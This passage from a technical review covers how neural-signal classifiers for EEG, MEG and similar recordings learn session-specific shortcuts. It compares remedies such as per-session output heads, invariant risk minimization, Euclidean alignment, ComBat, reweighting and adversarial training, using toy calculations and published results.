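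The cancellation in a shared head can also fail. A deep network can combine the hum with the session signature into a feature that is positive for hum in A and for silence in B. That feature has a gradient of −64, so recognising the session reduces the loss again. Neither design removes hum that goes with the same label in every session, or slow drift in sessions with one condition per block.

#### Small sessions

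A linear head with 64 weights and an intercept can fit any labelling of up to 65 samples if the samples are in general position. The head for a session of 50 samples could therefore memorise their labels and bring the errors close to zero. The session would then contribute as little to training the shared layers as a one-class session does.

An intercept alone is much harder to overfit, but its estimate is still uncertain in a short session. The standard error is about 0.25 with 80 positives and 20 negatives, and about 0.79 with 8 positives and 2 negatives.

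### Full heads or only intercepts

Since the constant part of the session signature needs only an intercept, one can give each session its own b_g and share the weights w. With 64 features and 40 sessions, the designs need these numbers of output parameters:

| Output layer | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One pooled head | 65 |
| Shared weights, one intercept per session | 104 |
| A full head per session | 2,600 |

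Sharing weights across sessions is the safer default against shortcuts. Shared weights have little capacity to memorise a small session, and they prevent the classifier from associating the same artefact with different labels in different sessions.

Full heads are better when the signal itself looks different from session to session. If session B's amplifier doubled every voltage, the best weight for the signal would be 0.25 in B and 0.5 in A, so no single weight could be best for both. A shifted cap or a different brain can change which features matter as well as how large they are. In an intermediate design, each head is w + v_g, where all sessions share w and a penalty keeps the session-specific part v_g small.

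Statisticians have long used per-group intercepts under the name *fixed effects*. To estimate how training courses affect wages, for example, an economist may follow the same people for several years and give each person an intercept. The intercept absorbs everything about the person that stays the same, including unmeasured factors such as family background, so the estimate rests on changes within each person. The method cannot estimate the effect of anything that never changes within a person, which is the same limitation as in the one-class session.

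The alternative, *random effects*, treats the intercepts as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one. This pulls the intercepts of small groups towards the average and makes their estimates less variable. In a network, this is equivalent to the weight decay in the λ = 10 example, and training again partly rewards the network for recognising the session. Random effects models normally assume that a group's intercept is unrelated to its other features, which is false if the amplifier predicts the diagnosis.

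Fixed effects have a known bias in small groups. In logistic regression with two samples per group, the estimated weight tends to twice its true value, however many groups there are. One can avoid this by eliminating the intercept altogether. Take one positive and one negative from the same session. Given that exactly one of them is positive, the model's probability of picking the right one is

1 / (1 + e^(−w · (h(x₊) − h(x₋))))

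The intercept cancels throughout training, as does every feature that is constant within the session. Each session in the toy data contains 1,600 such pairs of one positive and one negative example, the same pairs used to compute the within-session AUROC. A network trained on these pairs therefore learns from the same comparison that the AUROC measures. A session with only one class has no such pairs.

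### Predicting for a new session

A session that was not in the training data has no head. The right way to supply one depends on how much is known about the session.

#### Calibration

With a few labelled samples from the new session, a researcher can freeze the shared layers and fit a new head, or keep the shared weights and fit only an intercept. Even one intercept needs a fair number of samples when the signal is weak. With eight positives and eight negatives, its standard error is 0.5. In the toy data, an error of that size moves the decision threshold by one standard deviation of the signal and lowers balanced accuracy from 60% to 56%. A user who only needs to rank the samples within the session doesn't need an intercept, because it does not change their order.

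Without labels, one can set the intercept so that the average prediction equals the expected share of positives. How well this works depends on how accurate that expected share is.

Another option is to use the labelled samples to choose among existing heads. *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders* (2026) does this with EEG recorded while people imagine movements, testing each person with heads trained on the others. The gain over the same network without subject-specific parts depended on the data set and the network, and one way the method failed was by choosing the wrong head.

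#### Averaging the heads

Averaging the heads requires no data from the new session. In the toy data, the intercepts of A and B average to zero and the signal weight stays at 0.5, which suits a balanced session. If three training sessions resembled A and one resembled B, the average intercept would be 0.69 and the classifier would be biased towards "positive".

Weights on an artefact behave the same way. They cancel only if the artefact pointed in opposite directions equally often and equally strongly. Otherwise, the average head keeps the remaining weight.

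#### Keeping the common part

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020) combine heads more carefully in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*. They write each group's head as a common part plus a specific part, train both, and discard the specific part before use. The method changes only the last layer of the network.

Deciding what counts as common is difficult because many different splits produce the same heads. Suppose three heads weight the signal and an artefact as (1, 0.9), (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.1). Taking their average as the common part gives (1, 0.5), which still relies on the artefact. Piratla and colleagues instead require the common part to be perpendicular to the directions in which the heads differ. These heads differ only in the artefact's weight, so the common part becomes (1, 0). They prove that this makes the common part unique, provided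 the heads vary in as many directions as the method allows for.

When the number of directions, k, is 0, the method is plain averaging, which suppresses noise well but keeps any artefact with a net link to the label. A larger k removes more artefacts but leaves more noise in the common part. In the speech experiments, k = 1 worked best with 50 or 100 training speakers, and with 200, no value above 4 did better than k = 4.

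The training loss has three terms. The first scores the predictions of the full heads, the second scores those of the common part alone, and the third enforces the right angles. In a small simulation with ten groups, ordinary pooled training gave weights of 1 for the signal and 0.2 for the artefact, while the decomposition gave 1 and 0.03.

On real data the gains were smaller. All figures are accuracies, in percent, on people who were not in the training data:

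| Task | People in training | Pooled head | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten Devanagari characters | 25 | 74.5 | 77.6 |
| | 50 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| | 76 | 85.5 | 87.3 |
| Spoken commands | 50 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| | 100 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| | 200 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| | 1,000 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

Training took about 1.1 times as long as for a pooled network. With 1,000 speakers the advantage nearly vanished, probably because that many speakers already cover most of the variation among new speakers.

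Piratla and colleagues also removed the loss terms one at a time, using the 76 writers. Heads with a common and a specific part, but without the other two terms, scored 84.4%, below the pooled head's 85.5%. Adding the right-angle term raised their score to 85.3%, and they reached 87.3% only with all three terms. So training separate heads and throwing away the specific parts can do worse than pooling if nothing controls what ends up in those parts.

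These experiments do not test a session confound, because the task was to recognise characters and words, and knowing the writer or speaker presumably gave little information about which one a sample contained. The method would probably keep the shortcut on the toy data. A weight of 1.386 on the session feature fits A and B equally well, so the feature looks common. The loss on the common part is also an ordinary pooled loss, with the same gradient of −60. The method is better suited to artefacts like the lamp's hum, whose link with the label changes from one session to the next.

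### Requiring one head for every session

Separate heads allow the best head to differ between sessions, whereas *invariant risk minimization* (IRM) requires features on which the same head is best for every group. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) reason that if the best head changes from group to group, the features contain something unstable.

Solving this exactly is hard because every candidate set of features requires finding the best head for each group. The practical version adds a penalty based on how fast each group's loss would change if all the network's scores were multiplied by a factor slightly above or below 1. The penalty grows with the square of that rate. If rescaling would reduce a group's loss, the head is not the best one for that group.

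Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on the coloured digits that the gradient starvation experiments later used. Colour predicts the label in training but misleads in the test. It is right 80% of the time in one training group and 90% in the other, so its best weight is ln 4 = 1.39 in the first group and ln 9 = 2.20 in the second, and no single weight is best for both. Shape is equally reliable in both groups, so the same weight suits both.

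| Training | Accuracy, training groups | Accuracy, test group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

This large improvement came from only two groups, but it depends on both colours appearing in both groups. The exact condition applies only to feature values that occur in both groups, and it requires each value to imply the same probability of a positive label in one group as in the other.

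On the toy data, that condition gives the wrong answer. The session feature satisfies it, because the feature is +1 only in A and −1 only in B, so no value can be compared across sessions, and a single weight of 1.386 is best for both. The signal alone does not satisfy it, because a reading of zero means an 80% chance of "positive" in A and a 20% chance in B. Signal and session together satisfy it, but using both gives the pooled classifier again.

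Adding sessions C and D, which reverse the label rates on each amplifier, would reveal the amplifier shortcut, because the amplifier's best weight would be positive in some sessions and negative in others. A feature that identifies each of the four sessions would still pass IRM's test. IRM and per-session intercepts therefore address different problems. IRM can remove the lamp's hum, which separate heads would learn, while the intercepts can absorb a constant session signature that IRM would leave in.

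Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found further weaknesses in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They analysed data with stable features and features that vary by environment, their word for a group. In the linear case, IRM recovers the right predictor if there are more environments than varying feature dimensions, and otherwise relies on the varying features. This condition is hard to meet with recordings, since a session signature can involve dozens of electrodes at many frequencies. In the nonlinear case, they proved that a predictor can nearly satisfy the penalised objective and behave well in training, yet have almost zero accuracy once the varying correlations reverse. They also assumed the same share of positives in every environment, so their analysis doesn't cover the toy data, where label rates are unequal.

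*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a case in which the stable feature predicts the label better than the unstable one in every training environment. In this case, a practical form of IRM still relies more on the unstable feature than pooled training does, and adding similar environments does not help.

*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) describes IRM Games, a variant that connects the two approaches. The final classifier is an ensemble of heads, one for each environment. Training adjusts each head to lower the loss in its own environment, given what the other heads contribute. The heads therefore learn as parts of a combined prediction, unlike heads that a researcher averages after training.

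### Experience with separate heads

Shared layers with separate heads are common in neuroscience and often work well. The reason for using them is nearly always that brains or neurons differ.

The clearest case is models of the mouse visual cortex, which predict how neurons respond to a video. No neuron in one mouse has an exact counterpart in another, so a model cannot use the same outputs for every mouse. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* describes the usual framework, in which a shared core turns the video into features and a readout with separate linear weights for each neuron turns those features into predicted activity.

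Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained such a core on more than 900 minutes of responses from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted new readouts for four other mice, together with small modules for the animal's viewpoint and behaviour. They measured performance as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise. With the frozen core, less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse were enough for a median score above 0.65, while networks trained on one mouse alone needed more than 60 minutes.

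That is good evidence that shared layers can learn something general while the heads handle individual differences. It is only weak evidence about shortcuts, because the network predicts the recording mainly from video, which contains no trace of the amplifier or the electrode.

The same is true of the Algonauts 2025 challenge. Teams received functional MRI recordings, which track blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, from four people who had each watched about 65 hours of television and films. They had to predict the activity of 1,000 brain regions during films that were not in the training data. Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs*, came fourth with a shared head plus a correction for each person. They also tested the parts separately. The scores are correlations between predicted and recorded activity on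 material held out from training:

| Output layer | *Friends*, season 6 | *Life*, a nature documentary |
|---|---|---|
| One head for all four people | 0.273 | 0.183 |
| One head per person | 0.302 | 0.194 |
| Shared head plus one per person | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| A separate network for each person | 0.294 | 0.179 |

Separate heads clearly beat the single head, and adding the shared head to them made almost no difference. Sharing the earlier layers also helped, as the last row shows. But everybody watched the same films, and nothing in the input revealed whose brain the network was predicting, so the single head had no session shortcut to use. It lost accuracy because it had to make the same prediction for all four people, even though their brains differ.

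Other teams used similar designs. The winning network, *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), has a separate linear output layer for each person. Its score fell from 0.31 to 0.29 when the team trained a separate network per person. Corsico, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) finished eighth with a linear head per person, which they chose because brain organisation differs between people (*The ISLab Solution to the Algonauts Challenge 2025*). The ranking doesn't show which output layer is best. Scotti and Tripathy (2025), who were on the fourth-placed team, conclude in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* that architecture hardly mattered and that the way teams averaged many models determined the order.

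In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to the winning network on 25 people and tested it on 695 others. Without any data from the new people, the network predicted a group's average response better than most individual members' own recordings did. Predicting one person's responses still required calibration, and brief further training on at most an hour of that person's data improved those predictions significantly.

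In audio, separate heads are used more often for different tasks than for different recordings. In *Label-Efficient Audio Classification Through Multitask Learning and Self-Supervision*, Lee, Gong and colleagues (2019) trained one network with a head for tagging sounds and others for removing noise, sharpening low-resolution audio and predicting the next moment of a waveform. Tagging accuracy rose from 55.3% to 56.9% on the same recordings, and to 61.4% when the extra tasks also used 500 hours of unlabelled speech. Training on the extra tasks first and on tagging afterwards raised it to 62.0%. The benefit came from the additional tasks and data, and the experiment involved no link between recording and label.

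None of these studies compares a pooled classifier with per-session heads on recordings in which the session predicts the label. The argument that per-session heads protect against shortcuts therefore rests on the derivation.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. It could start with recordings that have plenty of both labels in every session, then remove samples until half the training sessions are 80% positive and the other half are 20% positive. It would compare a pooled head, a pooled head with balanced weights, shared weights with per-session intercepts, and separate full heads. Every candidate would get the same small calibration set and be tested on balanced sessions held out of training.

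An experiment on separate heads would need to measure both balanced accuracy and within-session AUROC. For logistic regression on the toy data, separate intercepts only correct the threshold and leave the within-session AUROC at 0.64. In a deep network, separate heads might also raise the AUROC, if the shared layers learn the signal better once the session signature is no longer useful. But the signal's gradient is no larger than before, so this improvement is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

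## Correcting inputs and features for the session

Separate output heads handle session differences at the last layer. Other remedies change the recordings, the sampling of training data, the first layers or the loss. All of these remedies risk removing real signal when label rates differ between sessions, because part of the signal is then itself a difference between sessions.

In the toy data, the product of label and signal averages 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences between positives and negatives within a session. The other 0.09 comes from the session averages. Session A has more positives, so its mean signal is +0.15, while session B's is −0.15. A's higher average could equally come from its amplifier, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two explanations.

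### Before the network

#### Standardising each session

Standardisation subtracts the session's mean, m_g, from each feature and divides by the session's standard deviation, s_g:

x′ = (x − m_g) / s_g

This removes a constant offset and a difference in gain. Subtracting the mean turns the toy session feature into zero everywhere. But it also removes the 0.09. If A has a share p of positives and B has 1 − p, the fraction of the product that remains is 4p(1 − p):

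| Positives in A / in B | Label × signal before | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.25 | 0 |

Within a session, positives and negatives stay as far apart as before, so the signal's AUROC stays at 0.64. They are harder to separate across sessions because positives now average 0.10 in A and 0.40 in B, and the signal's pooled AUROC falls from 0.64 to 0.59. If each session contains only one class, positives and negatives both average zero, and the signal no longer separates them.

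A researcher can avoid this loss by estimating the mean from data in which the target is equally common in every session, such as a rest period before the task. That does not help with a disease, which is present at rest too. In training data, the researcher can instead average the mean of the positives and the mean of the negatives, which gives zero in both toy sessions and leaves the signal intact. A new session has no labels, so only the plain mean is available, and it depends on the share of positives. If 80% of the new samples are positive, subtracting the mean lowers every signal value by 0.15.

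#### Euclidean alignment

Many EEG tasks depend on how strong a rhythm is at each electrode and how electrodes vary together. Euclidean alignment standardises these properties for a whole session:

1. For each trial X, a table of C electrodes by T time points, compute the covariance Σ = XXᵀ / T. Its diagonal holds the power at each electrode.
2. Average the covariances over the session to get Σ̄.
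3. Replace each trial with Σ̄^(−1/2) X.

Every session then has the same average covariance, with a power of 1 at each electrode and no correlation between electrodes. The procedure uses no labels.

*Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders* tested alignment on 44 people from four data sets, who moved or imagined moving their hands or feet. The researchers estimated Σ̄ from each person's first 24 trials. Alignment raised the accuracy of three ordinary networks on new people by a median of 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points and helped 77% to 89% of the people, depending on the network. Everybody performed or imagined both movements, so alignment did not have to separate the effect of the person from the effect of the class.

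Alignment would necessarily weaken the pooled difference between classes in the toy data. Suppose an electrode's power is 2 in positive samples and 1 in negative ones. The average power is then 1.8 in session A and 1.2 in session B, and alignment divides each sample's power by its session's average. Positives end up at 1.11 in A and 1.67 in B, and negatives at 0.56 and 0.83. Positives still have twice the power of negatives within each session, but the ratio across the whole pool drops from 2 to about 1.6. If each session contains only one class, every sample ends up with an average power of 1.

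Using the first 24 trials creates a further risk when the experiment has one condition per block. If one session begins with positives and another with negatives, the positives in the first session and the negatives in the second both end up with a power of 1.

#### ComBat harmonisation

ComBat is a correction for batch effects in gene measurements that researchers have since applied to brain data. It describes each feature as

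x = α + βy + γ_g + δ_g ε

Here y is the label, β its effect, γ_g the session's shift and δ_g the scale of the noise ε in that session. ComBat estimates the shifts and scales of all features. It pulls a session's estimates towards their average over features, which steadies them when the session is short. It then removes them:

x′ = (x − α − βy − γ_g) / δ_g + α + βy

If the researcher leaves the label out of the model, ComBat works much like standardisation and removes the same part of the signal. Including the label lets ComBat estimate β from comparisons within sessions, which preserves the toy signal.

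Including it has two drawbacks. First, any error in β becomes part of the corrected data. In the toy data, the within-session comparisons estimate the class difference with a standard error of 0.18. An ordinary comparison on the corrected data gives the same difference but a standard error of 0.14, so the evidence looks stronger than it is. Second, the formula requires each sample's label whenever δ_g is not 1. A new sample has no label, and correcting the test set with its true labels would be leakage.

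When each session contains only one class, the disease effect β and the difference between the two amplifier shifts enter the model only as a sum. Every way of splitting that sum fits the data equally well, so ComBat cannot separate the disease effect from the amplifier effect.

#### What a network can recover

Correcting the inputs does not stop a network from recognising the session. *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders* also trained a linear probe to identify nine people from the features of EEGNet, a small convolutional network. The probe scored about 22% on aligned data with an untrained network and 67% after training, compared with 70% and 82% on unaligned data. Alignment had removed the simplest signs of identity, but training brought much of the information back into the features. Identity did not predict the movement here, so these results are evidence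 that the features encoded identity, but not that the classifier used it.

Filters have the same weakness. Ludwig, Bakas and colleagues showed in *EEG-D3* (2025) that restricting EEG to 8–40 Hz hides eye blinks from view. But when they trained a network with two layers of filters to reconstruct the original signal, it recovered most of the blinks, even in people it had not trained on. A classifier could therefore learn to recover blinks too, though training would encourage this only if blinks helped to predict the label.

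### In sampling

A researcher can also leave the recordings unchanged and reweight the samples. If session g has n_g samples, of which n_gc belong to class c, each class c sample in that session gets the weight n_g / (2 n_gc). Each of the two classes then has half of the total weight in every session.

At the start of training every error in the toy data is 0.5. Each entry in the last two rows below is the number of samples × weight × error × label × feature:

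| | A, positive | A, negative | B, positive | B, negative | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Weight of each | 0.625 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.625 | |
| Push on the session feature | +25 | −25 | −25 | +25 | 0 |
| Push on the signal | +6.25 | +6.25 | +6.25 | +6.25 | 25 |

Dividing by 200 gives a gradient of 0 for the session feature and 0.125 for the signal. In the pooled classifier, these gradients started at 0.30 and 0.125, and the signal's fell to 0.08 once the classifier relied on the session feature. Here the session feature's gradient stays at zero as the signal's weight grows, because the errors on positives and negatives shrink equally. The classifier therefore never comes to rely on the session feature, even with only one output head. Logistic regression ends with weights of 0 for the session and 0.5 for the signal, and it classifies about 60% of both positives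 and negatives correctly in each session.

Unequal weights make the estimates noisier. Each toy session of 100 samples carries about as much information as 64 equally weighted samples. With 99 positives and 1 negative, it would carry only about as much as 4, because the one negative supplies half the total weight.

Another problem is that large networks can memorise the rare samples. Suppose a network has memorised the 20 negatives in A and the 20 positives in B but still has an error of 0.5 on everything else. The two −25 entries in the table become zero, and the session feature's gradient returns to 0.25. Permanently discarding surplus samples is safer in this respect, because both classes are then equally easy to memorise, but it leaves only 40 samples per session.

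*Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals* (Inserra, Chalmeti and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling to balance classes within each person. The data come from 23 people who watched 18 film clips and rated their emotions. In each training step, every selected person contributes one recording with a low rating and one with a high rating, each cut into ten windows, so a person's identity does not predict the rating. However, all ten windows of a recording share a label, so a classifier can still predict the rating by recognising the recording or the clip. Inserra and colleagues did not compare this sampling with an unbalanced version, so its benefit is unmeasured.

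Reweighting is impossible for one-class sessions. The missing class has no samples to which a weight could apply.

### At the input layers

#### An encoder for each person

*Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders* reverses the order described in the last section, where shared layers were followed by separate output heads. Each person has their own encoder (the first layers of the network), and all the encoders feed one shared classifier. The paper calls the encoders "heads", but unlike output heads, they are at the input end of the network.

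Each person's encoder must produce features that the same shared classifier can use. In principle, each encoder can therefore learn the correction its person needs, whereas Euclidean alignment applies a fixed one. The training curves support this. Alignment lowered the shared network's final validation loss from 0.50 to 0.34, but with separate encoders the loss was 0.38 without alignment and 0.40 with it. The researchers conclude that either method can replace the other, and that separate encoders are no more accurate than a shared network adapted to the new person in the same way.

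Separate encoders would not remove a label shortcut. In the toy data, A's encoder could add a constant to its features that raises every score by 1.386, and B's could lower every score by the same amount. This has the same effect as an intercept for each session, but the constant is harder to replace because it is inside the encoder. Using A's encoder for a new person would also bias that person's scores toward "positive".

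A full encoder is also larger than necessary. The researchers replaced it with an adapter, a small correction to the input of a shared network:

X′ = X + U_k D_k X

For person k, D_k combines the C electrodes into r new signals, and U_k adds these back to the electrodes in different proportions. The adapter has 2Cr parameters per person, which is 44 for 22 electrodes and r = 1. A full encoder has between 1,000 and 100,000. These are the balanced accuracies on new people, in percent, averaged over the four data sets:

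| Network | Full encoder | Adapter, r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 71.6 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 74.2 |
| CTNet | 70.5 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 75.4 |
| AttentionBaseNet | 72.8 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.1 |

A small linear correction therefore seems to be enough to handle the differences between people in these tasks. But an adapter can make all of one person's recordings stronger, so it can still carry a label shortcut if the classifier relies on power.

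A new person has no encoder. The researchers took 48 labelled trials from that person, chose the existing encoder with the best balanced accuracy on them, and trained it further on the same trials. To see how much the choice mattered, they also picked the encoder that did best on the test data, which would not be possible in real use. The table shows the change in median balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a shared network on aligned data:

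| Data set | Network | Chosen by calibration | Chosen by test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014-001 | EEGNet | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| BNCI2014-001 | CTNet | −4.2 | +2.1 |
| BNCI2015-001 | EEGNet | +5.3 | +14.6 |
| BNCI2015-001 | CTNet | +4.6 | +12.2 |
| Weibo2014 | CTNet | −7.2 | −3.7 |

Choosing the wrong encoder explains much of the disappointing performance, but not for CTNet on the last data set, where even the best encoder scored below the shared network. The right-hand column is also somewhat too favourable, because the highest of several noisy test scores tends to be high partly by luck. The distance between the two classes in an encoder's features, measured on the calibration trials, correlated with later accuracy at 0.63 to 0.76. Using this measure might improve the choice of encoder, but it also requires labels.

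#### Telling the network the session

A session embedding is a list of numbers that a network learns for each session and receives along with the signal. *Multi-Session, Multi-Task Neural Decoding from Distinct Cell-Types and Brain Regions* (Azabou, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses session embeddings in POYO+, a network that decodes what a mouse sees and does from the activity of its neurons. POYO+ also has an embedding for each of its 12 decoding tasks. It adds the session and task embeddings together to form a query, which determines what information the network collects from the neural features. It then adds the query to that information and passes the result through a linear output layer.

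Part of the session embedding reaches the output as a constant, like an intercept. The rest influences which features the network uses, so the network can also apply different rules to different sessions, as it can with full output heads.

The session embedding can hide the shortcut or reinforce it, depending on which weights encode the session's label rate. Suppose the embedding acts as an intercept for each toy session and starts at zero, while the amplifier's trace is still in the input. Under plain gradient descent, the trace's weight grows twice as fast as each intercept, because both sessions contribute to its gradient and only one contributes to each intercept's. The trace ends up with 0.92 of the total offset of 1.386, and the intercept with 0.46. If a researcher then sets the embedding to zero for a balanced new session from A's amplifier, the classifier still labels about 96% of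 the samples positive.

Starting each intercept at the session's label rate, as with output heads, avoids this. The embedding then holds the whole offset, so identifying the amplifier does not help the network fit the labels.

POYO+ needs labelled data to learn the embedding for a new session. Azabou and colleagues kept the recordings of 30 mice out of training and used 60% of each to adapt the network. Learning new embeddings for the neurons and the session was usually enough. *NeuroLens* (2026) describes a similar procedure for POYO, an earlier version. It keeps the shared layers fixed and trains new embeddings together with a new output head for an unseen day.

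An embedding is less risky when the network learns it without labels. In *MEG-GPT*, Huang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the next moment of a magnetoencephalography (MEG) recording from the moments before it. MEG measures the magnetic fields of brain activity, and the recordings came from 612 people at rest. The network's input is the sum of embeddings for the current signal pattern, the brain region, the time and the person. Training used no diagnosis or task labels, so there were none that a shortcut could predict.

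The personal embeddings stored individual traits. When Huang and colleagues generated artificial recordings for each person, a simple classifier could match these to the real person more often than chance. The researchers discarded the personal embeddings before moving to another data set, in which 19 people looked at faces and pressed buttons. A linear classifier on the network's features distinguished four kinds of event with 59% accuracy in new sessions of known people, compared with 54% from the raw signal and 25% by chance. For a new person, accuracy rose from 41% to 49%, and to 51% after further training. The researchers did not train a version without personal embeddings, so these gains may come entirely from the large amount of additional data.

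### In the loss

#### Penalising recognisable features

Adversarial training adds a second output head that tries to identify the person or session from the shared features. This head minimises its own loss, L_session, as usual. The shared layers minimise

L_target − λ L_session

A network's shared layers can be trained to learn features that predict the target but make the session hard to identify. The usual implementation adds a second head that predicts the session and uses *gradient reversal*, which multiplies that head's gradient by −1 before it reaches the shared layers.

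*Conservative Subject Invariant EMG-based Gesture Recognition* (Rafiei and Mousavi, 2026) applied this to the electrical activity of forearm muscles. The paper combined it with a triplet loss, which pulls together the same gesture made by different people and pushes different gestures apart. Another mechanism adjusted the weights of the two extra losses during training. The table gives mean percent accuracy on people not in the training data. Ranges cover different loss weights and training schedules.

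| Training | 36 people, 6 gestures | 10 people, 10 gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark | 78.2 | 41.3 |
| Their network, gesture loss only | 81.75 | 60.85 |
| Adversarial loss added | 81.3–81.7 | 60.9–61.5 |
| Triplet loss added | 81.4–81.8 | 60.9 |
| Both, with adjusted weights | 84.48 | 61.44 |

The network achieved most of its improvement over the benchmark without either extra loss. Adding the adversarial loss alone changed accuracy by less than one point. The full method raised mean accuracy by 2.7 points on the first data set, but accuracy for the worst-classified person was 22%, compared with 37% for the plain network. On the second data set, mean accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy for the worst-classified person rose from 47% to 59%.

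These results are a weak test of shortcut removal, because everyone performed the same set of gestures and so identity gave little information about the label. In the toy data, the adversarial loss would work against the target. Any detector of the target also gives some information about the session, so features that reveal nothing about the session could not contain one. Even the signal's sign identifies the session 56% of the time. If each session contains only one class, removing all information about the session also removes all information about the label.

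Giving the second head samples of one label at a time, or using the within-session weights from the sampling method, can reduce this conflict because the target then no longer distinguishes the sessions. Neither option helps with one-class sessions.

Even where labels are balanced, a low score from the second head does not prove that the session information has gone. Inserra and colleagues, who also use gradient reversal, warn that neither the training objective nor a low score from one such head establishes independence. The shared layers have been trained only against that head, so a different classifier may still identify the session. They can also raise the head's loss by making it confidently wrong. With two sessions, reversing the answers of a head that is always wrong identifies the session every time. A fairer check is to freeze the network after training and train a new, stronger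 probe on its features.

Removing identity also leaves other irrelevant features in place. Inserra and colleagues looked for changes to the EEG that would reverse their classifier's decision. In all 202 reversals they tested, changing only the first and last quarter-second of each six-second window was enough. The windows were cut at fixed intervals, so signs of emotion should not be concentrated at their edges. The classifier's architecture may explain this reliance on the edges, because it uses the final states of a forward and a backward pass through each window.

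#### Comparing samples from the same recording

One can choose a training task in which session information is useless, instead of penalising that information. Shin and colleagues did this after finding that NeuroHeed relied on recognising the trial. They first train an EEG encoder to match each EEG segment to the speech the listener was hearing at that moment. The wrong answers, called negatives, are other speech segments from the same attended speaker in the same trial.

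Let z be the features of the EEG segment, a⁺ those of the matching speech and a⁻ those of a negative. The similarity s(z, a) is the cosine of the angle between the two, averaged over the segment, and τ is a constant. The loss is

−log [ e^(s(z, a⁺)/τ) / (e^(s(z, a⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(s(z, a⁻)/τ)) ]

If z depended only on the trial, it would be the same for every segment in that trial and could not favour the matching one. With N negatives, the average loss could not then fall below log(N + 1), the value for guessing. To do better, the encoder has to find something that changes between segments. Drift within a trial also changes, so the encoder could still memorise which drift goes with which training segment, but that would not help on an unseen trial.

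The researchers compared this choice of negatives with two others. The figures are percentages of segments from unseen trials for which the EEG features were closer to the attended voice than to the ignored one, with standard deviations over 16 runs:

| Source of negatives | KUL, 2 s | KUL, 5 s | KUL, 10 s | DTU, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored speaker | 55.9 ± 4.8 | 39.6 ± 15.0 | 39.6 ± 17.7 | 64.6 ± 1.4 |
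| Any speaker in the batch | 64.2 ± 6.0 | 64.1 ± 7.8 | 65.8 ± 6.5 | 70.8 ± 1.1 |
| Attended speaker, same trial | 59.6 ± 1.5 | 65.6 ± 2.1 | 67.3 ± 3.4 | 71.6 ± 0.9 |

Negatives from the ignored speaker gave the worst results, as expected, because the model can then identify the right speaker just by recognising the trial. Negatives from the same speaker and trial gave only slightly higher accuracy than mixed ones at 5 and 10 seconds, and lower accuracy at 2 seconds on KUL. Their clearest advantage is that results varied much less between runs on KUL.

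In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a network to extract the attended voice using the encoder's features. The complete two-stage system scored 62.3% on unseen KUL trials and 70.4% on DTU. M3ANet, a system trained in a single stage, scored 48.4% and 50.2%, about what guessing would give.

The KUL result depends on the second stage of training as well as on the negatives. This stage gives more weight to segments in which the EEG features clearly favour one voice. If they favour the ignored voice, as in about a quarter of KUL segments, the network learns to extract that voice instead, and so to follow the EEG features even when they point to the wrong speaker. When the researchers dropped those segments, accuracy on KUL fell to 42.7%. Training the encoder without the shortcut was therefore not enough to make the rest of the system use it properly.

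The listeners in these tests also contributed other trials to the training data, so 62.3% and 70.4% do not measure performance on new people. The method also needs a second input that can match something that varies within a recording. It has no direct equivalent for diagnosing a disease from EEG alone.

### Separating components before classification

EEG-D3, the method of Ludwig and colleagues, learns the parts of the signal first and leaves the choice between them to a researcher. It works in three steps:

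1. Train a network to tell from which part of a trial a 1.5-second window came. The trial has 16 time bins, and the network has 16 separate branches, each with one frequency filter and one output, called a component. A different linear layer for each data set converts the components into a prediction of the bin.
2. Examine when each component is active, at which electrodes and at which frequencies, and keep those that reflect the target.
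3. Freeze them and train a small classifier on top.

A constant session signature does not help in step 1, because every session contains all the time bins in equal numbers. The network does learn artefacts that occur at a fixed point in each trial, because they are useful for this step, but it learns them in separate components. On four data sets of real and imagined hand movements, Ludwig and colleagues identified one component for eye blinks and one for the brain's response to the cue on the screen. They kept only two others, which followed the motor rhythms that weaken during a movement and rebound after it, and trained a six-parameter classifier to distinguish movement from rest.

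The test replaced the rest periods before each trial with control trials, in which people saw the same cues but stayed still. EEGNet and a newer network, EEGConformer, lost 16 to 18 points of balanced accuracy. EEG-D3 gained 3 points on the start of the movement and lost 2 on the period after it. All tests used people absent from training, so splitting the data by subject had not revealed that the ordinary networks relied on cues or blinks.

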